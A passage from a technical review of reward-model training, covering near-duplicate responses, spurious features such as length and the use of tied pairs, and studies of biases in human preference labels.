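B does best against D, and the copy makes that result count twice. A's fitted reward falls from about 0.13 to about 0.10, and B's rises from about 0.07 to about 0.20. The model now predicts that labelers will choose A over B less than half the time, although their preferences haven't changed and 60% of them still choose A.

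The reversal is possible only because no single set of rewards fits these labels. If A and D are equal and A beats B 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model implies that B beats D 40% of the time, but in these labels B beats D 65% of the time. When labels follow one Bradley–Terry model exactly, win rates rank the responses correctly whatever the mix, so a duplicate can't reverse the ranking. Duplicates therefore matter more when the labelers' rewards differ more.

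Consistent labelers can still produce such data. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population with three types of labelers, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. In this population, adding a copy of one response changes which of the other two has the highest reward.

Some developers have several labelers vote on each pair and train on the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a voting rule named after Arthur Copeland. Majority voting doesn't remove the problem. If a tie counts as half a win, A leads B in the example by 1.5 to 1 with one D, is level at 2 to 2 with two Ds, and trails 2.5 to 3 with three.

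Exact copies are easy to find and merge. Near-copies are harder, and Halpern and colleagues expect many of them in preference data, because a language model sampled repeatedly tends to give a few answers in many wordings. Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one has only a small effect. More exactly, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that, after adding a response within ε of an existing one,

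- the new response and its near-copy have rewards within δ of each other, and
- the reward of every earlier response has moved by at most δ.

Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test because adding even an exact copy of a response can change the rewards of other responses. Paraphrase tests on a finished reward model check only whether near-copies score alike. Checking whether a near-copy changed the scores of other responses requires training a second model without it.

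### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy makes near-copies share their influence. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight w of a response is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They multiply the loss for the pair (y, z) by w(y) · w(z) and weight the penalty on large scores in the same way.

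Suppose A, B and D in the example each start with a third of the weight. The two copies of D then get a sixth each, and A and B keep their thirds. A's weighted average against the others is again 0.55 and B's is 0.525, so A stays ahead.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones under two main conditions. Labelers' rewards must change only gradually with distance in the space, and the data must contain enough comparisons of every pair to give accurate percentages. The fit still ranks by a weighted win rate, so it does not recover the mean reward or resolve disagreements among labelers.

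Their case study used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both to write responses to "Describe Paris" and to play the labelers. The simulated labelers had three sets of tastes:

| Share of labelers | Favorite topic | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The two datasets each had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions. Descriptions in the first focused on food, art or romance, and the second added restaurants, a topic nearly the same as food. Procaccia and colleagues trained small neural networks on numerical representations of the texts and averaged the results over 20 runs.

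The win-rate rule predicts that if the simulated labelers followed their tastes exactly and treated restaurants as food, romance would lead art 0.55 to 0.50 in the original data and trail it 0.50 to 0.57 once restaurants were added. The standard reward model did switch its top topic from romance to art. The weighted model's average scores stayed roughly the same, and romance remained its top topic.

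This is a success for the theory, because each text appeared in only one comparison and the networks had to generalize across texts to score them. But Procaccia and colleagues chose the tastes and topics to make a reversal likely. They acknowledge that the study does not show how common the problem is, and that ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide so sharply into topics. The study also involved no human labelers.

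Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize these weights because two nearly identical items can receive very different ones. In Procaccia and colleagues' own example, three points sit at corners of a square and a fourth is added close to one of them. The new point gets a weight of about 0.40, and its neighbor's weight drops from 0.375 to 0.025. The robustness theorem still holds because it depends on the near-copies' combined weight. But if two responses are less alike than their positions imply, somebody could add one that takes nearly all the weight from a better one. Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose other weights that treat near-copies more equally, though they designed them mainly for combining benchmark scores, not for training reward models.

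Both methods need someone to supply the measure of similarity. The answers "About ten minutes, then cool it under cold water" and "About four minutes, then cool it under cold water" differ by one word, but for a person boiling an egg, one is right and the other is wrong. A general-purpose text representation may well place them close together. If it does, the assumption that rewards change gradually with distance fails, and the weighting treats a correct answer and a mistake as near-copies. A measure that reliably separated them would already have to encode which differences between responses matter, which is much of what the reward model is supposed to learn from the labels.

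## Theory: how correlated surface features gain weight, and what ties do

In the four quiz pairs earlier, length and correctness always went together, so the labels could not separate their effects. Real data usually contain enough exceptions to separate them in principle. Moya and colleagues nevertheless argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that a spurious feature will usually keep some weight even with unlimited data. Their algebra is correct, but whether it applies depends on how the labels are produced.

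### Two statistics that set the weights

The analysis covers DPO with a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, and the same algebra applies to a linear reward model. Suppose the reward is θ_core times a response's quality plus θ_length times its length. For each pair, let Δ hold the two differences, chosen minus rejected. The Bradley–Terry loss reaches its minimum where the average of

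(1 − σ(θ·Δ)) · Δ

is zero. For small margins, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4, with an error below 0.02 up to a margin of 1. Substituting this gives

θ = 2Σ⁻¹μ,

where μ is the average of Δ and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries.

Take a dataset in which the chosen response is ahead by 0.5 in quality and 0.4 in length on average. Both features are in units that make the average squared difference 1, and the average product of the two differences, which plays the role of a correlation, is 0.6. Then

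θ_core = 2 · (0.5 − 0.6 · 0.4) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.81,

θ_length = 2 · (0.4 − 0.6 · 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.31.

Moya and colleagues split the length weight into two parts. Mean bias, which comes from chosen responses being longer on average, contributes 1.25 here. Leakage, which comes from the correlation between length and quality, contributes −0.94. A positive correlation reduces the weight on length because quality already explains part of why longer responses win.

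Their theorem states that if either the mean difference or the correlation is nonzero, the length weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it vanishes only for the rare values of μ and Σ at which the two contributions cancel exactly. More pairs from the same source only make the estimates of μ and Σ more precise, so the length weight converges to 0.31, not to zero.

### Labels that depend only on quality

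A standard result about logistic regression seems to contradict the theorem. If labels follow a Bradley–Terry model in which only quality matters, and the data vary enough to distinguish the features, then with unlimited data the loss has its minimum at the true weights, where the weight on length is exactly zero however strongly length and quality are correlated.

The two results are compatible because such labels produce the rare cancellation that the theorem excludes. If labelers look only at quality, chosen responses are longer only because better responses tend to be longer. In the example, the average length difference would then be 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3. The table shows the fitted weights for this and other length differences, with everything else unchanged.

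| Average length difference, chosen minus rejected | Core weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 (labels depend only on quality) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 1.56 | −0.94 |

In the third row, chosen responses are longer on average, yet the model gives length a negative weight. The chosen responses are shorter than expected for their quality, so at equal quality the shorter response tends to win. Knowing that chosen responses are longer is therefore not enough to predict even the sign of the weight a reward model will learn. We also need to know how length varies with quality, which is hard to measure because nobody has a full record of quality.

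The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on treating μ and Σ as free quantities, when in practice the labels link them. The proof never uses the paper's assumption that human preferences are invariant to spurious features. Combined with Bradley–Terry labels and a model that has access to all the core features, that assumption removes the lasting weight. In the example, only the extra 0.1 of length needs explaining.

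### Where the extra weight comes from

Simulations by Moya and colleagues show several ways a spurious feature can keep its weight. In some of the linear ones, the simulated labelers responded directly to the spurious features, like labelers who prefer long answers.

In their neural-network simulation, by contrast, each response has a hidden quality that determines the labels, and the model receives only noisy signals of it. Some signals count as core and others as spurious, but the spurious ones carry information about quality that the core ones lack, so any good predictor would use them. Similarly, if careful writers tend to give longer answers about eggs, length can help a reward model that cannot check cooking times predict quality.

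A third cause is near-perfect confounding. In an experiment with hotel descriptions, the correlation between spurious attributes and quality was 0.99. In a small demonstration with a linear reward model, one core feature and the spurious feature always changed together, as in the quiz pairs. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this demonstration, because it requires Σ to be invertible.

A spurious feature can also gain weight temporarily. When training starts from zero weights, the first step moves them in the direction of μ, so length gains weight at once if chosen responses are longer, even when its final weight should be zero. Moya and colleagues simulated this with labels that depended only on core features. The spurious weights rose above the level the formula gives, then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 steps. A developer who stops training early could therefore keep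 a shortcut that longer training on the same data would have weakened.

One of the linear simulations does not fit this account. According to its listed settings, the labels depended only on the core features. Yet even after training on 50,000 pairs, accuracy stayed just below 50% on test pairs where the spurious features had the opposite sign. An unrestricted fit to such labels should have lost its weight on the spurious features. The experiment capped the total size of the weights, which can spread weight across correlated features, but the cap alone seems unlikely to explain such low accuracy.

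A length weight, whatever its source, does no harm on new pairs that resemble the training data, and may improve accuracy there. It does harm when the relation between length and quality changes. In the example with a length weight of 0.31, length adds about 0.12 to the average margin of the better response and quality adds 0.41. If better responses were instead shorter than worse ones by the same amount, length would subtract about 0.12, and the average margin would fall from 0.53 to 0.28.

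Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance under such a change into two terms. The first is estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second depends on the weights that unlimited data would produce, so more pairs from the same source can't reduce it. This is true whatever the origin of those weights, including labelers' preference for longer responses.

### Adding the missing symmetry

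Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses, which ordinary preference data lack, and labels one response in each pair "chosen" by coin flip. The loss function stays the same.

For a tie with margin m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.81 at a margin of 1 and 1.13 at a margin of 2. An ordinary label rewards any margin in the right direction. A tie penalizes a margin in either direction, and since the two responses match in quality, the model can reduce that margin only by relying less on the features in which they differ.

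In the formula for the weights, ties add nothing to μ because the coin flips cancel. They add only to the entry of Σ for squared length differences. One tie per ordinary pair, with an average squared length difference of 1, raises that entry from 1 to 2. So does one tie for every four ordinary pairs if the length differences are twice as large. The weights become

θ_core = 2 · (2 · 0.5 − 0.6 · 0.4) / (2 − 0.6²) = 0.93,

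θ_length = 2 · (0.4 − 0.6 · 0.5) / (2 − 0.6²) = 0.12.

The length weight falls by about 60%, and the core weight rises from 0.81 because the model relies less on length in its place. As more ties are added, the length weight would approach 0 and the core weight would approach 1. An ordinary penalty on large weights would have applied to both features. If the labels depend only on quality, ties change nothing, because the length weight is already zero.

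The guarantee is weaker when there are several spurious features. Suppose that long responses also tend to contain more bold type. Ties between responses that differ only in length will lower the weight on length, but some of that weight can move to bold type, which still predicts the labels. The theorem of Moya and colleagues therefore includes an extra condition that excludes sets of ties that increase the overall reliance on spurious features. Ties between responses that differ in many features at once reduce this risk.

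### Experiments with ties

In the linear simulations, the spurious weights shrank about as much as the theory predicted. The neural-network simulation was a harder test because a fixed random network scrambled the core and spurious signals before the reward model received them. Without ties, the model ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly when the spurious signals favored the wrong response, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on these pairs rose to about 70%, although ties helped only a little in the smallest datasets.

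Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose the better of two hotels from their descriptions. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, such as building age and lobby size, correlated closely with quality in the 5,000 training pairs but had no effect on it.

Ties made up 30% of the training data in the bottom two rows of the table. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. In the high-contrast ties, one hotel was picked at random to have the most attractive value of every spurious attribute, and the other had the least attractive. In the low-contrast ties, these attributes followed quality as usual, so they differed little between the two hotels.

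| Training data | Spurious attributes follow quality | Unrelated to quality | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so the quantity of data can't explain the ten-point difference between the models trained with them when the attributes were reversed. Oddly, the model with high-contrast ties did better with reversed attributes than with unrelated ones, possibly because reversed attributes reduce every margin a little without changing its sign, while unrelated ones sometimes outweigh a small difference in quality.

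A moderate number of ties produced most of the gain. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on reversed attributes rose from 64% with no ties to 86% when ties made up half the data, and about half of that improvement came from the first 10% of ties.

These results support the mechanism, but the experimenters created every spurious feature in them and could vary each one at will. The hotel experiment also used DPO, so it tested a policy's implicit reward, not a separate reward model.

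### Choosing which ties to train on

Ties differ in how much they correct. In *Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, Moya and colleagues derive the effect of a single one. Suppose a reward model prefers the longer version in a tie by a margin m. A label for the longer version pushes the weights further toward length with strength 1 − σ(m), and a label for the shorter version pushes them back with strength σ(m). The average push against length is the difference between these, halved:

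½ · [σ(m) − (1 − σ(m))] = ½ · tanh(m/2).

The size of this push depends partly on the margin, which is the gap between the model's scores for the two versions. The margin contributes a factor that is zero when the scores are equal, 0.23 at a margin of 1 and 0.45 at a margin of 3, and that never exceeds 0.5. The difference in features between the two versions sets the direction of the push and also scales its size. In DPO, β multiplies the push as well.

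A large margin also suggests that the two versions differ in the features the model relies on most, so the push is more likely to be in a useful direction. If the feature differences in ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about three times as much as one with a margin of 1. Computing the margins requires only scoring the two versions, with no further training.

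Some ties can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Suppose a model gives length a weight of 0.4 and bold type a weight of 0.1, and the two features are unrelated in ordinary pairs. The average squared difference is 1 for length and 9 for bold type. Moya and colleagues measure reliance by the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin, which here is 0.4² · 1 + 0.1² · 9 = 0.25. Now add a tie between a long version with little bold type and a short version with more. The model prefers the long one, so training lowers the length weight, say to 0.35, and raises the bold weight, say to 0.13. The margin on the tie shrinks as intended, but reliance on ordinary pairs rises to 0.27.

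Moya and colleagues tested these predictions in linear models by adding ties one at a time and refitting the model after each. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in reliance for 99.8% of ties, including every tie predicted to increase reliance.

They then compared choosing the ties with the largest margins to choosing ties at random. In the emoji test, they took real pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, always labeled the safe one as chosen, and inserted blue diamond symbols so that the safe response usually had more. The test pairs in all four settings reversed the correlation between the spurious features and the label.

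| Setting | Ties with the largest margins | Random ties needed for similar or lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Language model, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Language model, emojis | 500 | 750 |

Training on 500 ties selected by margin gave 92% accuracy on hotels, compared with 75% for 500 random ties. On emojis, the figures were 68% and 59%. Selection mainly reduces the amount of training needed, since a developer must still create the whole pool of ties and train a first model to score it.

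High accuracy on reversed pairs could also mean that the model had learned the opposite shortcut, such as a preference for fewer emojis. To check for this, Moya and colleagues tested the models with spurious features that carried no information. In the linear setting, accuracy on these pairs was 71% without ties, 77% with 100 random ties and 80% with the 100 ties that had the largest margins, so selecting ties by margin had reduced the shortcut and not merely reversed it. Training with the full pool of 500 ties slightly lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training, from 86.0% to 84.2%. Some loss is expected because the spurious features in that simulation carried real information about quality.

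### The difficulty of finding equal pairs

Neither paper gives a reliable way to find equally good responses in natural data. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hidden and that developers must estimate it from noisy human judgments or imperfect reward models. They found that small, random quality differences between tied responses did little damage. Quality differences that correlate with length are more serious.

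The two-feature example shows why. The table again has one tie per ordinary pair, but in the last two rows the tied responses differ in quality by half a unit for every unit they differ in length.

| Ties added | Core weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Truly equal | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Longer version is really better | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| Longer version is really worse | 0.77 | 0.36 |

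The third row could arise if a program lengthens answers by adding useful detail and a developer treats each longer answer as tied with the original. The model then learns a slight penalty on length. The fourth row could arise if people who like long answers decide which pairs are equal. They will tend to judge a long answer equal to a shorter one that is better, and training on these ties strengthens the model's reliance on length, which the ties were meant to weaken.

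If developers can name the spurious feature, they can alter it directly, as with the emojis, which can be deleted to restore the original text exactly. Length is harder to alter without changing the content. For features that nobody has identified, Moya and colleagues suggest pairing responses taken from other prompts, much like the neutral pairs in Liu and colleagues' robust reward model. For example, two answers about tax are equally useless for a prompt about boiling an egg, but they differ in many surface features at once. However, a neural network might learn to ignore length among irrelevant answers and still reward it among relevant ones.

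Selecting ties by margin could also work less well if some pairs labeled as ties differ in quality. The edits in the *Selective Tie Learning* experiments left quality unchanged by design, so a large margin could only reflect a shortcut. With natural text, a reward model may prefer one version by a large margin because the edit removed a fact or introduced a mistake. Choosing the ties with the largest margins would then favor these mislabeled pairs.

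## Studies of human labels: order, length and format

The weight a reward model gives to length depends on how often labelers choose the longer response and why. Researchers have counted these choices in many datasets, but they know much less about the reasons because few studies change one thing about a pair of responses and ask people to judge it again.

### First or second on the screen

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slight tilt toward the second response in a dataset that NVIDIA released for training reward models. Three to five labelers judged each pair, rating one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option to call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. The second response came out ahead in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. In the other 22%, the rounded average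 was zero.

Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations and cannot tell which is right. Labelers may favor whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second explanation could account for the whole split only if the order were quite uneven. For example, if a stronger model won 60% of its comparisons with a weaker one, it would have to come second in about two thirds of the pairs.

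The gap is widest among slight preferences, at 18.5% for the second response and 14.8% for the first. Among firmer preferences, it is only 23.1% to 21.7%. This pattern would appear if labelers used position to break ties, but also if the model that wrote the second responses was slightly better. The labelers' helpfulness ratings for each response favor the second by about as much, but the labelers saw both responses while rating them, so position could have affected those ratings too.

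Showing the same pair in both orders would separate the two explanations. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, adapted such a test from AI judges to crowdworkers, using 750 pairs. The test counts how often the first position wins both times and how often the last position does. The figure for people, which covers only the higher of these two counts, was 20%, compared with about 25% for someone choosing at random. A perfectly consistent labeler would score zero, so these labelers were inconsistent. A bias toward one side would appear as a gap between the two counts, so the higher count alone is poor evidence of one.

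Position can strongly affect people's choices when the options are otherwise identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

### What a position bonus does to a scalar reward model

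Suppose that the whole tilt in HelpSteer2-Preference is position bias. Leaving out the pairs without a winner, the split is about 53 to 47. In a Bradley–Terry model, this amounts to a bonus for the second response of

log(41.6 / 36.5) = 0.13.

If the better response has a true margin of m, labelers choose it with probability σ(m + 0.13) when it comes second and σ(m − 0.13) when it comes first. With randomized order, the overall probability that they choose it is the average of the two.

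| True margin | Choice rate without bias | With randomized order | With the better response always second | Margin learned in that last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal responses, one always second) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.0% | 75.6% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 2.13 |

Randomizing the order almost eliminates the bias and shrinks the learned margins by less than 1%, as slightly less careful labelers would.

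If a company always shows its better generator second, a scalar reward model adds the whole bonus for appearing second to its score for that generator's style, as in the earlier example where the newer model always appeared on the left. When the order is only partly imbalanced, the effect is roughly proportional to the imbalance. If the better generator appears second in 60% of pairs, the model learns a margin of about 1.02 when the true margin is 1.

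A reward model therefore learns a false preference only if uneven sampling and position bias, the two explanations that Wang and colleagues could not separate, occur together. Uneven sampling alone leaves the labels accurate, and position bias alone makes them slightly noisy.

Even then, 0.13 is small next to the differences that labelers notice, but it could still affect a policy. If two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, and the KL penalty has a β of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the one with the extra 0.13 79% of their combined probability.

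### What labelers saw before

Labelers judge many items in a row, and earlier items can influence later labels. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) studied 908 Americans who each labeled a batch of 50 tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. Tweets were assigned to batches and ordered at random, so without order effects, the share given each label should have stayed level from the first tweet to the fiftieth. But the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hateful", and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive".

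Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom but cannot test this, because everyone who labeled a given batch saw its items in the same order. They acknowledge that failed randomization could also have produced the slope. The effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and screen layout.

Other work makes a sequence effect plausible. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a labeler reported that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. Survey researchers have known for decades that the order of questions can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that questions about opinions are more vulnerable to this than questions about facts, and preferences between chatbot responses are often closer to opinions.

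Pairwise comparison offers some protection, though. If a tired labeler becomes more lenient toward both responses by the same amount, the leniency cancels in the margin, as does any shift that depends only on the prompt. Carelessness does not cancel, because it makes choices more random or makes labelers rely on things they can see at a glance. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a website where the French government collects votes on chatbot responses, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. The speed at which a response appears may also sway them, and the text does not record it.

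### How often the longer response wins

How often people choose the longer response varies widely between datasets. In Human-155k, a pool of human preference data, people chose the shorter response in 40.3% of pairs, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). A few pairs were equal in length, so the longer response won just under 60% of the time. The crowdworkers in the study by Koo and colleagues chose the longer response 52% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, people comparing responses in Hindi for relevance preferred the longer one in 85.6% of cases.

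Some audits report average lengths instead. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, chosen responses are only about three words longer on average than rejected ones, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes that length alone can't effectively separate the two. The averages are even closer in Tülu 3, an open dataset that relies on AI labelers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports 443.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) for chosen responses and 441.3 for rejected ones.

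Such counts do not determine even the sign of the length weight, as the earlier two-feature example showed. If all pairs have the same difference in length and the longer response wins 60% of the time, the average length difference is 0.2 on that example's scale. With the example's other numbers, the length weight is −0.31 when the correlation between length and quality is 0.6, as in the example, but 0.21 when the correlation is 0.2. For the same reason, the balance in Tülu 3 does not guarantee that a reward model trained on it will ignore length.

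The length imbalance also depends on how developers filter the data, even if the labels stay the same. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* tested methods for keeping only the most useful tenth of Human-155k. One of them, TracIn, which estimates how much each example influences the trained model, reversed the imbalance by keeping a subset in which the shorter response won 80.6% of the time. In the subset kept by another method, TRAK, the shorter response won 45.3% of the time.

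The choice of generator can also reverse the usual pattern of chosen responses being longer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* built its preference data with small, weak language models, and the rejected responses were longer. The paper attributes this to weak models sometimes repeating themselves until they reach the length limit.

### When length is a fair sign of quality

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer response predicted the preferred one slightly better than chance in each of three preference datasets. They point out that length may be a legitimate feature, since a longer answer can hold more information. Only one of the datasets, WebGPT, has labels from people who compared the answers directly. Of the other two, one uses upvotes on a technical forum and the other uses pairs that a program generated from good and bad instructions.

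In some data, length and quality almost always go together. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares outputs constructed to differ in quality. The better output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and people picked the better output 66.9% of the time. We can't tell from these choices whether people responded to quality or to length, just as we couldn't separate correctness from word count in the four quiz pairs.

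Twelve of the labelers then returned to make 300 further judgments, this time comparing the excellent output with a new, longer version of a weaker one. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison still does not isolate length, because the longer version may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed its quality in other ways.

Length can be misleading in answers to medical questions. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of responses to clinical cases, found that preferred responses were systematically longer, yet preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. A labeler can judge whether an answer is thorough much more easily than whether it is safe. Longer clinical cases also led to many more inaccurate and harmful responses.

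In some settings, people prefer brevity. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that Reddit users tended to favor concise, informal comments on questions about academic life, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1, judging the same pairs, favored longer and more formal ones. Replacing human labelers with this model would therefore change the length preference in the data, even if the responses stayed the same. However, Reddit scores come from votes on public comments rather than direct choices between two responses, so factors such as when a comment appeared may have influenced them.

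### Lists, jargon and rewritten answers

Format can be a stronger predictor of the label than position. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to identify list formatting and jargon in the responses from 2,500 examples in the Skywork collection, which many open reward models use for training. When only one of the two responses was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

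In log-odds, these formatting advantages are 0.64 and 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the second position in HelpSteer2-Preference. Shuffling the responses does not remove the formatting advantages, because the formatting moves with the text.

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human choices, but Skywork pools several datasets that different teams built in different ways. The pooled figures don't show whether labelers liked lists or whether better models wrote more of them.

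To find out what people think of the features themselves, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite responses to make one feature stronger while changing as little else as possible. They then had it rewrite the result to make that feature weaker, so that both versions in a pair had gone through the model. Three online participants judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

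| Feature | Chosen in Skywork when only one response had it | Chosen by people in the rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 65.5% | Preferred, and more clearly than in Skywork |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% |
| Greater length | Not compared this way | 33.7% |

People liked lists in both settings. They mostly rejected jargon and extra length that added no content. After the researchers dropped ties and split votes, about 90 pairs remained for each of those two features, so the percentages favoring them could be off by about ten points, but both would still be well below half.

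This is some of the best evidence on why longer responses win in ordinary data. If people disliked the longer version of the same answer two times out of three, the 60% share in Human-155k probably reflects things that tend to accompany length, such as detail and completeness, more than a preference for length itself. The comparison is imperfect because the online participants were not the people who labeled Human-155k, they judged answers to one-sentence questions in English, and a model told to lengthen an answer without changing anything else will often produce clumsy prose.

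If labelers value detail and not length, length remains useful to a reward model for predicting their preferences only where the model can't detect the detail itself.

### Labelers who miss a swapped choice

HelpSteer2-Preference includes written justifications to help show why people chose a response. Wu's experiment gives reason to doubt such explanations. It adapts a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly replaces what a person chose and then asks for their reasons.

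Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 response pairs from HH-RLHF, with the sides randomized. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants a single response on a new page, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. In four trials per person, the response shown was actually the one they had rejected.

Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval, 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 caught none. In one trial, a participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to share a name with Lucifer. The page then showed a response stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

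The 91% figure may overstate how often people missed the swaps. Two AI raters counted a justification as detection only if the participant explicitly said the response shown was not the one they had chosen, so merely criticizing the text did not count. Some participants reported no swap but gave justifications that fit their original choice, and nine people who had flagged no swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterward.

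The swaps also came after the choice, so they did not affect the original labels. A person can have a good reason for choosing a response and forget a minute later which response they chose, particularly if both were short chatbot texts on a subject that didn't interest them. But the experiment does undermine the use of justifications to separate core features from spurious ones, because participants readily explained choices they had not made, much as the stocking shoppers explained differences that did not exist.

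In the study, participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Two independent labelers would agree that often if each picked the better response about 67% of the time and all pairs were equally difficult. This suggests a real but weak signal. Agreement among OpenAI's trained contractors for InstructGPT was much higher, at 72.6%.

### Labels without a stable preference

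Low agreement can mean that people want different things, or that they have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should find out which it is before they decide how to combine the labels. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- a genuine preference, which stays the same over time and across wordings;
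- a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind;
- a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no opinion who has to give one;
- a measurement artifact, such as a misread task.

In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classify 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. But they selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these percentages don't indicate how common either kind is among labels in general.

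PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are, also identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. Human labels therefore at least partly lack the paraphrase invariance that developers want from reward models. However, three pairs is a small sample, and raters may reasonably see a difference between prompts that the researchers consider equivalent. People can also drift in how they use a rating scale, which is less of a problem when they compare two responses directly.

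In PluriHarms, unstable answers shifted the pooled average in one direction instead of canceling out. The less consistent half of the labelers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company could not easily screen for inconsistency when hiring labelers.

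Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these people were not simply inattentive, since the PluriHarms labelers had passed attention checks and rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. They leave open the harder objection that models trained on such data work well in practice, so the unstable labels may do little harm.

Developers often deal with instability by discarding pairs that labelers disagree on. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the widest spread of answers and then the 22% that averaged to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The remaining labels are more reliable, but agreement rose partly because the filtering removed disagreements, so the increase is little evidence of whether the labelers were interchangeable to begin with.

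When a labeler has no preference, whether the label does any damage depends on how the labeler picks. Random picks between two equally good responses work like the ties in the experiments by Moya and colleagues, and discourage score differences between the two. Picking by position has the same effect if the order is random. Picking the longer response does not, because randomizing the order doesn't change which response is longer. If a fifth of all labels came from people who always picked the longer response, and length made no difference to the other labels, the longer response would win 60% of the time. An audit could find the same 60% if longer responses were somewhat better.

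## Training experiments that plant a regularity or scramble the labels

Researchers can't tell by auditing existing labels whether labelers like long answers or good answers tend to be long. They can find out by changing the pairs or the labels, training a new reward model on the result, and comparing it with a model trained on the original data. Any difference larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the change.

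### A hundred pairs with lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) planted a preference for bold type or for lists in the training data. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and deleted the pairs that contained the format. They then added pairs that each contained a formatted chatbot response and the same response without the format, always labeling the formatted version as better. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs made in the same way as the added ones. A model with no preference for the format would choose the formatted version half the time.

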